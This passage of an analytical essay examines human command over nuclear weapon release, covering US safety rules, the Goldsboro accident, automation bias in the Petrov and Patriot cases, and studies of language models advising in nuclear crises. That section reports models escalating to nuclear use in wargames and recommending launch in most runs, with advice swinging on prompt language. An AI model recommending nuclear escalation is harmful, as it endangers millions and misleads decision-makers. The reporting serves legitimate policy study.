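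CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, offers a reason to accept this arrangement. It argues that human control of autonomous weapons is most effective when people exercise it throughout the targeting process. Planners have time, maps and legal advice that a launch officer lacks, so a serious mistake about a target is probably easier to catch in planning than in the final minutes.

This is a good argument against relying on the release command alone, but planners could do most of the legal work and the person giving the command could check whether anything important had changed. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2025), in *Where Would We Be with Nuclear Weapons Without International Law?*, explain that their legal commentary is meant to help everyone involved in nuclear operations understand their responsibilities under international law. If that includes launch officers, they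 need to know what they are attacking and when someone last reviewed the target, because without this information a separate command mainly identifies a person to blame afterwards.

The legal reason is therefore strongest for a commander with current intelligence about each target, and perhaps for a bomber crew still in contact with such a commander. It is weak for today's silo crews, and giving them fifty keys would not change that unless they also received information that could lead them to refuse.

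### One permission for a whole patrol

A state could claim to satisfy a human-command rule by giving the command very early. For example, an uncrewed submarine might leave port with ten nuclear torpedoes on a seventy-day patrol. Before it sails, an admiral chooses ten targets and permits the submarine to attack them if certain conditions arise. On day sixty, the software concludes that they have and releases the torpedoes, and the admiral could say that a person approved each release.

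The per-weapon rule would not allow this, because the admiral acted before any authorising order. The timing of the command matters as much as the number of commands, so the rule would also forbid the admiral from signing ten separate permissions before the patrol.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, makes a serious argument for permissions of this kind. Devitt observes that people cannot deliberate at the speed of some machines, and lose concentration when a slow machine does nothing of interest for weeks. Devitt proposes that people do their thinking beforehand and record it in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

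Under Devitt's proposal for autonomous weapons in general, commanders would first get to know the system through trials and simulations, which could slow down fast sequences and speed up slow ones. They would then specify what the system may do, and would be responsible for its later actions because they had made an informed choice. The proposal does not set limits for any particular weapon.

This is partly plausible for nuclear weapons, since an admiral with three weeks to consider a target may well judge it better than one with three minutes. Nuclear planning already relies on careful work done long before a crisis, and the rule does not prevent that work.

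The medical comparison is less helpful once the planning is over. A care directive takes effect when the patient can no longer decide, but during most of a submarine patrol the national leaders still can, so no directive is needed. The comparison fits better if an attack has killed them. Britain's letters to its submarine commanders are meant for that situation, but a captain still has to read the letter, consider whether it applies, and act.

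Devitt accepts that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they could reasonably foresee its consequences. The admiral might not be able to, because over seventy days a war could end, a hostile government could fall, or a target could lose its military purpose. A simulation can test whether the software recognises a port, but it can hardly cover every political change that would make an attack on the port senseless. Human Rights Watch lists limits on the time and space in which a system operates as elements of meaningful human control, and a permission covering an ocean patrol would set very loose limits on both.

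In the earlier formula, a permission given before departure makes d zero for everything people learn afterwards, unless they can contact the submarine to cancel the permission. Horowitz and colleagues warn that deploying uncrewed autonomous nuclear platforms could make accidents and miscalculation more likely. A permission lasting the whole patrol would add to that danger, because no person would have to act between the miscalculation and the attack.

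### Planned salvos and half-executed orders

The case for stopping between weapons is strongest in limited attacks, where a leader may want to see how the enemy reacts. But planners choose the weapons in a salvo to work together, for example to destroy all of an enemy's missile launchers before any can fire. If crews stop after four of ten releases, the enemy has suffered a nuclear attack and still has launchers to retaliate with. This could be worse than either finishing the attack or never starting it.

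A half-executed order can also create a legal problem. Planners may have judged the civilian harm proportionate because the whole attack would bring a large military advantage. If the attack stops halfway, it may cause much of the harm and achieve almost none of the advantage. Several states, including Britain, have declared that they assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Someone who reviews each weapon separately could therefore misjudge proportionality without knowing what the other weapons are for.

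Stops also make it less certain that crews will carry out a valid order, which Hayes describes as the purpose of Strategic Command's tests. Suppose that crews have a 1% chance of wrongly calling a halt before each release after the first. In a valid attack with fifty weapons, they would withhold fewer than one on average if each halt held back only one weapon, but more than ten if the first halt also stopped every later release. How much separate commands weaken a valid attack therefore depends largely on whether one officer's doubt can stop everybody else. A state could let officers withhold only their own weapons and let only the national leader stop the whole attack.

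This harm can be compared with the benefit for the same ten weapons, assuming that the first halt stops all the rest. With a 0.01 chance of a wrongful halt before each further release, a valid attack releases about 0.44 fewer weapons on average. If d is 0.5, a mistaken attack releases about eight fewer. If a weapon wrongly held back counts the same as one wrongly released, the chance to stop is worthwhile when more than about 5% of orders are mistaken. With only 15 seconds between releases, a mistaken attack releases about one weapon fewer, and the threshold rises to around 30%.

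However, it is hard to defend weighting the two errors equally. A wrongly released weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people in an avoidable war, while a weapon wrongly held back can often still be used later. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.5% and 4%. Nobody knows what share of real orders would be mistaken. The near misses that Perry and Collina describe suggest that false warnings are a danger, but people caught those errors before any launch, so those cases are not evidence of how often a mistaken order would reach the crews.

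The rule technically allows salvos, since ten officers could each command one release within the same minute. This would still limit the damage from one officer's isolated mistake and show who released each weapon, but it would give almost no protection against a false warning that they all believed. For that protection, a state would have to pause between at least some of the releases and give up some attacks that depend on weapons arriving simultaneously. Whether it could risk the delay while enemy missiles were on their way is part of a wider dispute about speed.

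If a state tried to avoid the choice by requiring pauses in limited attacks but not in salvos, it would remove them where an undetected mistake would release the most weapons. A false warning of a massive attack is also the kind of error most likely to make a leader order a salvo.

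## What a strict release procedure contains

A rule of one command per weapon is useful only if the weapon cannot leave its platform or explode without that command. The United States has published many of the rules by which it tries to ensure this. They start from four surety standards in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which call for procedures, physical safeguards and design features that:

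- prevent a nuclear explosion if a weapon is in an accident or a crew jettisons it in an emergency
- prevent people from deliberately readying, launching or releasing a weapon unless a competent authority has ordered it
- prevent the same things from happening inadvertently, both in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones such as a crash
- keep weapons secure.

The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen. Its handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* mentions the insiders' "always/never" rule, under which weapons must always work when they are supposed to and never detonate otherwise. All four standards support the second requirement.

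The procedure for a bomb on an aircraft has five steps. People authorise the weapon, prearm it (set it up so that release will start the sequence leading to detonation), unlock it from the aircraft and release it. The weapon then arms, mostly automatically, as it falls.

### Two people and a code

The two-person rule applies to every step that people carry out, and to maintenance and transport. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule guards against sabotage or a slip by one person, but it does little if both believe the same false message or conspire.

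The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) requires designers to ensure that, before authorised nuclear action begins, no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts can lead to a release. No single failed component may cause a release either. For silo missiles, a related rule used to stop any one operator from sending the authorisation "or" launch signal, but the 2023 amendment replaced "or" with "and". Read literally, the rule now forbids one person from sending both signals, but not from sending either alone, though the Air Force may not have intended that.

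The authorisation step relies on codes. A permissive action link is a coded lock, in or attached to the weapon system, that blocks arming or launch until somebody enters the right code. Bombers and silo missiles have their own similar coded systems. The crew receives the code with the authorising order and enters it to enable the later steps. The U.S. Air Force requires that a missile launch centre not hold enough information to launch anything before the order arrives. If a system can launch missiles selectively, launching some must not reveal the codes for the rest.

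Coded locks protect against thieves and against crews acting without orders. They do not protect against a genuine order based on a false warning, because the order comes with the right code. Engineers calculating the chance of an accident on a bomber must assume that the lock is already open, so the other layers must be safe enough without it.

### Separate acts for prearming and release

To prearm a weapon, the crew gives what the Air Force calls nuclear consent. On an aircraft with several crew members, two people must consent independently, using physically separate controls. If one person will fly the aircraft alone in combat, ground staff can set it up to require only one consent, but nobody can make that change in flight.

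The crew's act produces a signal that is very hard to produce by accident. According to the Department of Defense, the parts of a modern warhead that could set it off sit behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy. The gates in this barrier are switches called strong links. One of them opens only to a particular pattern of long and short pulses that signals human intent. The weapon does not store this pattern, so a person has to supply it. Lightning or a short circuit will almost certainly produce some other pattern, and the switch then locks in its safe position. The barrier could fail in a fierce fire, so designers add weak links, parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that break before the strong links do.

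These parts guard against accidents. If a crew has the code and intends to use the weapon, they will not stop it.

Release takes two further commands, one to unlock the weapon and one to let it go. A mechanical lock holds the weapon even if the release mechanism fires at full force. Unlocking it takes two separate human actions, and it locks again if it loses power or the crew withdraws consent. The U.S. Air Force sets these limits for normal conditions:

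| Event | Chance must be below |
|---|---|
| Accidental prearm signal | 1 in a million per aircraft over the system's lifetime |
| Accidental release while locked | 1 in a million per weapon position over the system's lifetime |
| Accidental release while unlocked | 1 in a thousand each time the lock opens |

The gap between the last two rows is a good reason to unlock weapons one at a time. If a crew unlocked all 16 bombs on a B-2 together, and each only just met the limit, the chance that at least one came off by accident would be about 1.6% (1 − 0.999^16). If the crew unlocked only the bomb it was about to drop, the other 15 would keep the much stronger protection.

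A strict procedure is meant to make stopping a release easier than starting one. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires two distinct human affirmations before software sends the final signal, but only one human action to withdraw consent. The software must then send a command to make the weapon safe, ahead of all other messages. Designers should also avoid any system that prearms a weapon unless an operator intervenes, which rules out having a human merely on the loop for this step.

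### Checks after the weapon has left

Even after a bomb or missile has left its platform, it should not be able to explode until its sensors detect the intended flight. Accelerometers, for example, can show whether a ballistic missile is climbing and coasting as planned. If the measurements match, a second strong link opens and arming can continue. This protects people nearby if a weapon falls off an aircraft on a runway or a missile fails early in flight.

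Before a guided missile can detonate, its computer must also confirm that the missile is on course to reach an authorised target. Otherwise, the weapon must block the nuclear explosion. This check catches navigation errors, but not mistakes by the planners who authorised the target. Flight sensors have a different weakness, because an accidental fall can produce readings very similar to those of an intended drop.

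### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), which presents a declassified report from Sandia, the US laboratory that works on weapon safety, records that both bombs were set to "safe". The crash still set off mechanical actions that a person would normally have to perform, and the fuzing sequence began in both bombs.

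One bomb came down by parachute, much as it would have in an attack. Parker Jones of Sandia, who reviewed the accident, counted four safety mechanisms on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One was not effective in the air, and the B-52's break-up defeated two more, leaving a single low-voltage switch. Jones pointed out that a disintegrating B-52 was likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion".

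The details in Hansen, *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, fit this account. The arming wires had pulled out, a timer had run down, the pressure switch had closed and the batteries had come on, while the arm-safe switch stayed at "safe". Hansen is probably wrong that the bombs lacked their nuclear capsules, without which a nuclear explosion would have been impossible, because a later posting by the National Security Archive describes the weapons aboard as a sealed type with the fissile material built in.

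The second bomb is in some ways more worrying. The impact with the ground moved its switch to the "armed" setting, so the kind of switch that saved the first bomb could fail in a crash.

The four layers were less safe than they sound because they shared a cause of failure, like human commands that all rest on one false warning. The break-up disabled or satisfied most of them at once, so safety then depended on the last switch.

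Modern strong links address this fairly directly, since pulled wires and running timers cannot supply the pattern that signals human intent. Today's weapons must have no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion per accident. The release lock would not have helped at Goldsboro, because safety depends entirely on the weapon itself when the aircraft breaks apart. The Air Force's limits on accidental release explicitly exclude weapons that come off in this way.

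A release command should therefore enable detonation as well as open the bomb rack. Detonation should be physically impossible unless people have supplied the signal for that particular weapon. Otherwise an accident could release and detonate the weapon without a human command.

### How close the rules come to one command per weapon

For aircraft, the published criteria come fairly close to a strict procedure. The U.S. Air Force requires the aircraft to address each weapon individually. If it can release several nuclear weapons, the crew must show human intent "at the time of release per target", using a control that does not stay on by itself. This makes it more likely that a bomber crew gives separate commands for cruise missiles as well as bombs, at least on newer aircraft, since those already in service need not be modified just to meet newer criteria.

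The requirement leaves three gaps. It applies to each target, so one act might release two bombs meant for the same bunker, whereas the per-weapon rule would require two acts. The crew's consent may stay on once the aircraft has reached a set control point or region, so the crew could give it well before the weapon leaves. It is unclear from the text whether consent given in this way could cover several targets.

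The U.S. Air Force also allows software to send the final release signal if people have already met the requirements for human intent, for example by authorising and prearming the weapon. This is reasonable if the software waits only a few seconds for the aircraft to reach the release point. It is much harder to defend if the wait lasts an hour, because the crew's decision may be out of date by then.

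The criteria for silo missiles have no per-target requirement. A launch must result from someone intentionally operating the controls, and four officers can meet that condition while launching fifty missiles.

Some of this may have changed. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the Air Force brought together more than 80 specialists in 2025 to rewrite the software manual. It wanted to keep up with new technology and give weapon programmes more flexibility. The most important detail for the per-weapon rule is whether people must still send the final signal in some cases or software may always do so.

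### Disabling a missile after launch

All the layers described so far either operate before release or run automatically afterwards. Some US warheads also have a command disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. But someone has to activate it manually, so it is useless once a missile is in flight.

In a 1990 article in Science and Global Security, Frankel argued for a way to destroy nuclear missiles after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Missiles on test flights already routinely carry equipment that lets safety officers destroy them if they go off course, but missiles on operational duty do not.

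The benefit of being able to disable missiles after launch could be very large. Suppose again that people learn of a mistake after ten minutes on average. If they could disable an intercontinental missile for 25 minutes of its flight, the chance of learning in time would be about 92%, or 46% if half of all mistakes were never discovered. With releases 15 seconds apart, the chance of stopping before the next one was only about 2.5%. Disabling after launch would also work against a rogue crew, which extra checks by that crew could not stop.

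The military's main fear was that an enemy would obtain the means to disable the missiles in a real war. A country could then launch its whole retaliatory force and have none of it reach its targets. Even a suspicion that this was possible might weaken deterrence, because an enemy who believed it could disable the missiles would have less to fear from striking first.

Governments already trust codes to protect the launch order itself, but I think this gives supporters less reason than it seems to trust codes to protect a disabling order. A thief could use a stolen disabling code without anyone's cooperation, whereas a crew would still have to act on a stolen launch code. Giving each missile its own code would limit the loss from one theft to one missile, but a design flaw common to all the receivers could still expose the whole force.

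Disabling missiles after launch would also not remove the risk of retaliation. The other side would probably have detected the launch within minutes and might retaliate before the missiles were due to arrive, so the launching government would have to admit the mistake quickly and be believed. Leaders who thought they could cancel an attack might also be readier to launch on an uncertain warning. The case for disabling is strongest for small accidental or unauthorised launches, where the missiles contribute little to deterrence, and weakest for a large retaliatory strike.

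### What a platform without a crew would need

The published US criteria for aircraft assume that the crew giving consent is aboard. The extension to uncrewed aircraft below is reasoned from those criteria and is not existing policy. The operators of an uncrewed aircraft would be far away, so their commands could arrive late, twice or not at all. Five additions to the criteria would deal with most of these problems.

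Each command would name a single weapon and a single target and would work only once, so a delayed copy of the command for the first bomb could not release the second. The aircraft would also have to authenticate the sender, as the Air Force already requires for critical signals sent by radio. Neither measure would help if the operators named the wrong target.

A release command would expire after a few minutes. Suppose that contact fails just after a command arrives, the aircraft can still act on the command until it expires, and news that the command should be cancelled takes ten minutes on average to arrive. With a one-minute limit, there is at most a 10% chance that the news comes while the aircraft can still release the weapon and nobody can stop it. This rises to 39% with a five-minute limit and nearly 100% with a one-hour limit. A short limit makes it more likely that a valid command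 expires because of bad weather or a slow link, and the operators then have to send a new one.

**Two operators in separate places** The Air Force's consent controls are physically separate. A strict procedure could go further and put the two operators in separate buildings with separate communications, so that no single intruder, fire or broken console could produce both consents. Ideally, the operators would also receive information by different routes.

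**The default is no release.** Silence, a fault, an unclear message or the loss of either operator's consent would leave the weapon locked. The Air Force's lock already returns to the locked state when consent ends, and under this procedure a lost link would count as withdrawn consent. The drawback is that an enemy could prevent a valid release by cutting the link.

**A strict release procedure records every act.** Nuclear software is already supposed to store the order of its past states. The record should also cover who consented or refused, when, and what information they had. A copy has to stay on the ground in case the aircraft is lost. The record would let investigators find a near miss that nobody would otherwise report, though it can't stop anything by itself.

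### One aircraft with two weapons

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carries bombs A and B, and an authorising order covers both, with A meant for an airfield and B for a command bunker. If all goes well, the release proceeds as follows:

1. At 10:00 the two operators receive the order and separately check that it is genuine. Both bombs are locked.
2. At 10:20 they check the latest intelligence on the airfield and each consent to a command for bomb A. It expires at 10:25.
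3. The aircraft's computer verifies the sender, weapon, target, time and both consents. It then prearms and unlocks bomb A only.
4. At 10:22, with both consents still active, the aircraft releases bomb A, which arms after its sensors detect the intended fall. The command is now used up.
5. For the next 18 minutes bomb B stays locked while the operators look for news of a mistake, a ceasefire or a change at the bunker.
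6. At 10:40 they consent to a new command for bomb B, and the aircraft releases it at 10:42.

If the second operator refuses at step 2 because a new report shows refugees on the airfield, the aircraft's computer has only one consent, so bomb A stays locked. The refusal and the reason go into the record and to the commander. The operators can still release bomb B at 10:42 if both consent. The aircraft then flies home with bomb A.

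The commander might replace the person who refused. Banning this would give one confused operator a veto over the national leader, but if commanders could keep replacing people until someone agreed, the second consent would be a very weak safeguard. A sensible compromise might be to let a replacement act only on a new command, after reading the reason for the refusal. US silo procedure is less strict, since the remaining crews can launch without those who refuse.

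In the third case, contact fails at 10:30, after the aircraft has released bomb A, which nobody can recall. Bomb B is still locked and has received no command, so it stays aboard while the aircraft follows its lost-link behaviour. If contact fails at 10:41 instead, the operators have already sent the command for bomb B, but their consent lapses when the link is lost, and the lock stays shut or closes again. When contact returns, they have to start again from step 2, with fresh intelligence on the bunker.

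This third outcome is an order carried out only in part. The strict procedure allows this, despite the military and legal problems it causes, because the alternative is to let an aircraft that nobody can reach release a nuclear weapon.

As a rough estimate, if each of the two operators wrongly refuses 1% of valid commands and the link works 95% of the time when it is needed, each valid command succeeds about 93% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95). Both bombs are released in about 87% of valid attacks, assuming the failures are independent. Most of the loss comes from the link, so removing the second operator would gain only about one percentage point per weapon.

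### Reviews that take account of AI

These layers can fail if the assumptions behind them are wrong, so people should test those assumptions before an accident happens. Isabelle Williams made this case in September 2026 in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

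Past reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgment is central to decisions. Williams argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, where it could shape what leaders believe before anyone gives an order. Williams therefore thinks a promise of human control is not enough by itself.

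The U.S. Air Force's software criteria partly support this worry. They are strict inside the release system, where programs may not modify their own instructions and software that cancels a release must run in a predictable order. Today's machine-learning systems would probably have great difficulty meeting these requirements. But the Air Force does not require nuclear safety certification for aircraft mission-planning software, on the grounds that an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data.

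That exemption was easier to accept when people did most of the planning. If an AI system proposes the target and the operator only copies it into the aircraft, every certified layer can work perfectly and the weapon can still go to a place that no person properly considered. A review limited to locks, codes and release software would not find this problem, so reviews also have to cover the planning tools and how operators use them.

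## Whether the human command is a real decision

An operator who enters a target selected by an AI system into an aircraft has formally chosen it but has added almost nothing to the choice. The same can happen with the command to release a nuclear weapon. Satellites and software might produce the warning, an AI system might draft the options and recommend one, and a person might approve it because they see no obvious reason to object. People would then have performed every required act without anyone judging whether to attack.

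A person improves on a machine's recommendations only by rejecting them more often when they are wrong than when they are right. Accepting every recommendation only adds a delay, while rejecting one in ten at random stops a few mistakes but blocks valid orders at the same rate. To do better, the person needs information or experience that the machine did not use.

### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov faced a false alarm in the early hours of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south-west of Moscow for the Oko early-warning satellites, as Chatham House recounts. Relations with the United States were very bad. The Soviet Air Force had shot down a South Korean passenger plane a few weeks earlier, and an American attack did not seem absurd.

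An alarm sounded and the word "LAUNCH" began flashing in front of Petrov. According to DePastino, writing for a US veterans' group, the computer had detected a single Minuteman missile that was due to land in 12 minutes. That figure may be wrong, because an intercontinental missile normally takes about half an hour. Petrov first assumed a malfunction. The alarm then sounded repeatedly until the system had reported five missiles.

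Sweeney (2022) explains in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. They already knew something, because an alert had gone automatically to the headquarters of the general staff. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* describes 15 seconds of shock in the control room. Petrov judged the report false less than five minutes after the alert began.

Petrov distrusted the new satellite system and had no confirmation from radar, but the small number of missiles was probably the strongest evidence of a false alarm. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, he had repeatedly been told in briefings that an American attack would be massive. Suppose the alarm alone made a real attack and a false alarm equally likely. If one real attack in 50 would begin with about five missiles, while half of all satellite faults would show that few, the odds of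 a false alarm rise to 25 to 1 (0.5 / 0.02). The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much a single fact from outside the computer can change the conclusion.

The clear radar was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar would have picked up the missiles minutes later than the satellites did. When Petrov decided, the radar would probably have been clear even in a real attack. The absence of missiles on radar became good evidence only afterwards.

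Petrov later called the decision partly a guess and mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut". It was still a good judgment on the evidence he had, although the same reasoning would have failed against a small surprise attack on Soviet command centres. He may not have prevented a war single-handedly, since the general staff also had the alert and might have doubted it too. He was assessing a warning and had no release command to give or withhold.

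### The Patriot shootings

In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system made the mistake that Petrov avoided. In two accidents they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy planes and missiles. Each accident began with an error in an automated decision aid, and the usual practice of relying on the automated settings made it easier for that error to lead to an attack.

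In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had. According to the inquiry, if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

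Petrov and the Patriot crew were both in the loop. Petrov had slightly more time, but more importantly, he had reasons to doubt the machine, while the crew had almost none. The crew also believed a missile was about to hit them, which made waiting feel far more dangerous.

Teaching people to distrust machines would not solve the problem. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a machine's output algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

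### How often people follow bad advice

Accidents do not show how common either error is, so researchers have turned to experiments. In a 2024 study in International Studies Quarterly, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

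People changed their answer after 23% of the advice they received. Those with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI seemed the most trusting, with an estimated 25% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 20% for people with the least and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier pictures, for which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task and took it three years later, after AI tools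 had become much more familiar.

The study also reports that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials in both groups. This probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets' figures cover 516 trials, which is almost every easy trial in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 is about 520). The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

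Participants did much worse when they could not check the machine's advice. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58% of their identifications. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, only slightly better than chance.

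Those who gave way had been less confident from the start, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap between 8% and 58% suggests that being able to check matters a great deal. A launch officer is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets, because an officer in a launch centre cannot verify a satellite warning.

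The largest experiment on serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), suggests the opposite. It used a close replica of a real AI targeting system and found that participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports that the participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes, as a co-author, what appears to be the same research. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study, but also that scholars have often assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

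This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but it is less reassuring about nuclear release. The study compared two sources of advice, so it does not show how often people would catch a wrong recommendation from either. A missile crew also never sees the machine's warning. It receives the national leader's order through a human chain of command, so a software error reaches it as an instruction from people, which even soldiers who are wary of algorithms might obey without hesitation.

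### Language models in nuclear crises

National leaders are more likely than launch crews to receive AI advice directly. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could summarise a crisis for them, draft options and recommend one. Researchers have started to test what such models would choose, but do not propose letting the models make nuclear decisions.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on or near a battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

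All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear action, and the game's random accidents escalated it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

The rules explain some of this. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. In one scenario, the player is told that the opportunity may not come again. No humans played under the same rules, so it is unclear whether people would have been more restrained. Companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

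*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than single decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the build-up over many turns and the different models. Neither percentage estimates what would happen in a real crisis.

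For a leader, the models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their average answer. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite answer.

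Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. With resources evenly split between the two sides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent deliberately left deaths and morality out of the prompt and made launching a guaranteed win, so these rates are weak evidence of the advice a government would get, but they do show that something unrelated to the military situation can reverse a recommendation.

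None of these studies included a human leader who could accept or reject the advice. They show that a model's recommendation needs checking, but not whether a leader under pressure would check it.

### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Peter Rautenbach, who writes on AI and nuclear weapons, is among those who hold that keeping a human in the loop does not make AI safe in nuclear decisions. One reason is that software can shape a decision before anyone notices there is one to make. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. If an AI system ranks twenty possible responses and displays the top three, the leader can reject all three but may never learn that a ceasefire proposal came ninth. The experiments above do not test for this, because their participants always knew the alternatives.

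Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI takes over sensing, targeting and parts of human judgment. Ideally, this would free people to think about larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful, but they may instead stop checking the AI's output. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls this habit "accept-and-forget thinking" and warns that fast, confident output can lead officers to assume the machine has already verified the answer.

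On the other side, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made a serious case in 2019 that well-used automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. The false alarm Petrov faced came from a crude machine. Better software might have recognised sunlight on clouds, compared the satellite data with other sensors and never raised the alarm. A president has ten minutes or less to decide, and faster analysis could leave more of that time for thinking.

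Both sides could be right, because better machines may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Suppose an old warning system produces ten false alarms a decade and officers catch 95% of them, so that 0.5 get through on average. If a new system produces one a decade, but officers who have never seen it fail catch it only 40% of the time, 0.6 get through. The new system is an improvement only if officers catch more than half of its false alarms.

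A state could try to keep the benefit by using AI mainly to question warnings. The system might look for signs of a sensor fault and show the evidence, without recommending an attack. The main risk is that it would cast doubt on a real attack, but a leader who waited for that reason may still be able to retaliate from submarines, while an attack made because of a false warning cannot be undone.

### Four conditions for a real decision

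For a release command to be a judgment, the person giving it needs enough time to check, independent information, authority to refuse, and training in which refusal is sometimes the right answer. These conditions depend on each other. Suppose a mistaken order reaches a crew. The chance that the crew stops it is

P(time to check) × P(the check reveals the error) × P(refusal, once the error is known).

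Suppose a crew has time to check 90% of mistaken orders, finds the error in 5% of those it checks, and refuses half the time when it finds one. It would stop about 2% of mistaken orders (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5). If it always refused after finding an error, it would still stop only 4.5%. If it instead found the error in half of the orders it checked, and still refused half the time, it would stop about 22%. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that making a poorly informed crew more willing to refuse would achieve little.

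The person deciding needs enough **time** for the particular check. Ten seconds may be enough to compare a picture of an aircraft with a guide. Finding out whether sunlight has caused a false satellite reading may take several minutes, and learning whether an enemy wants to negotiate could take hours.

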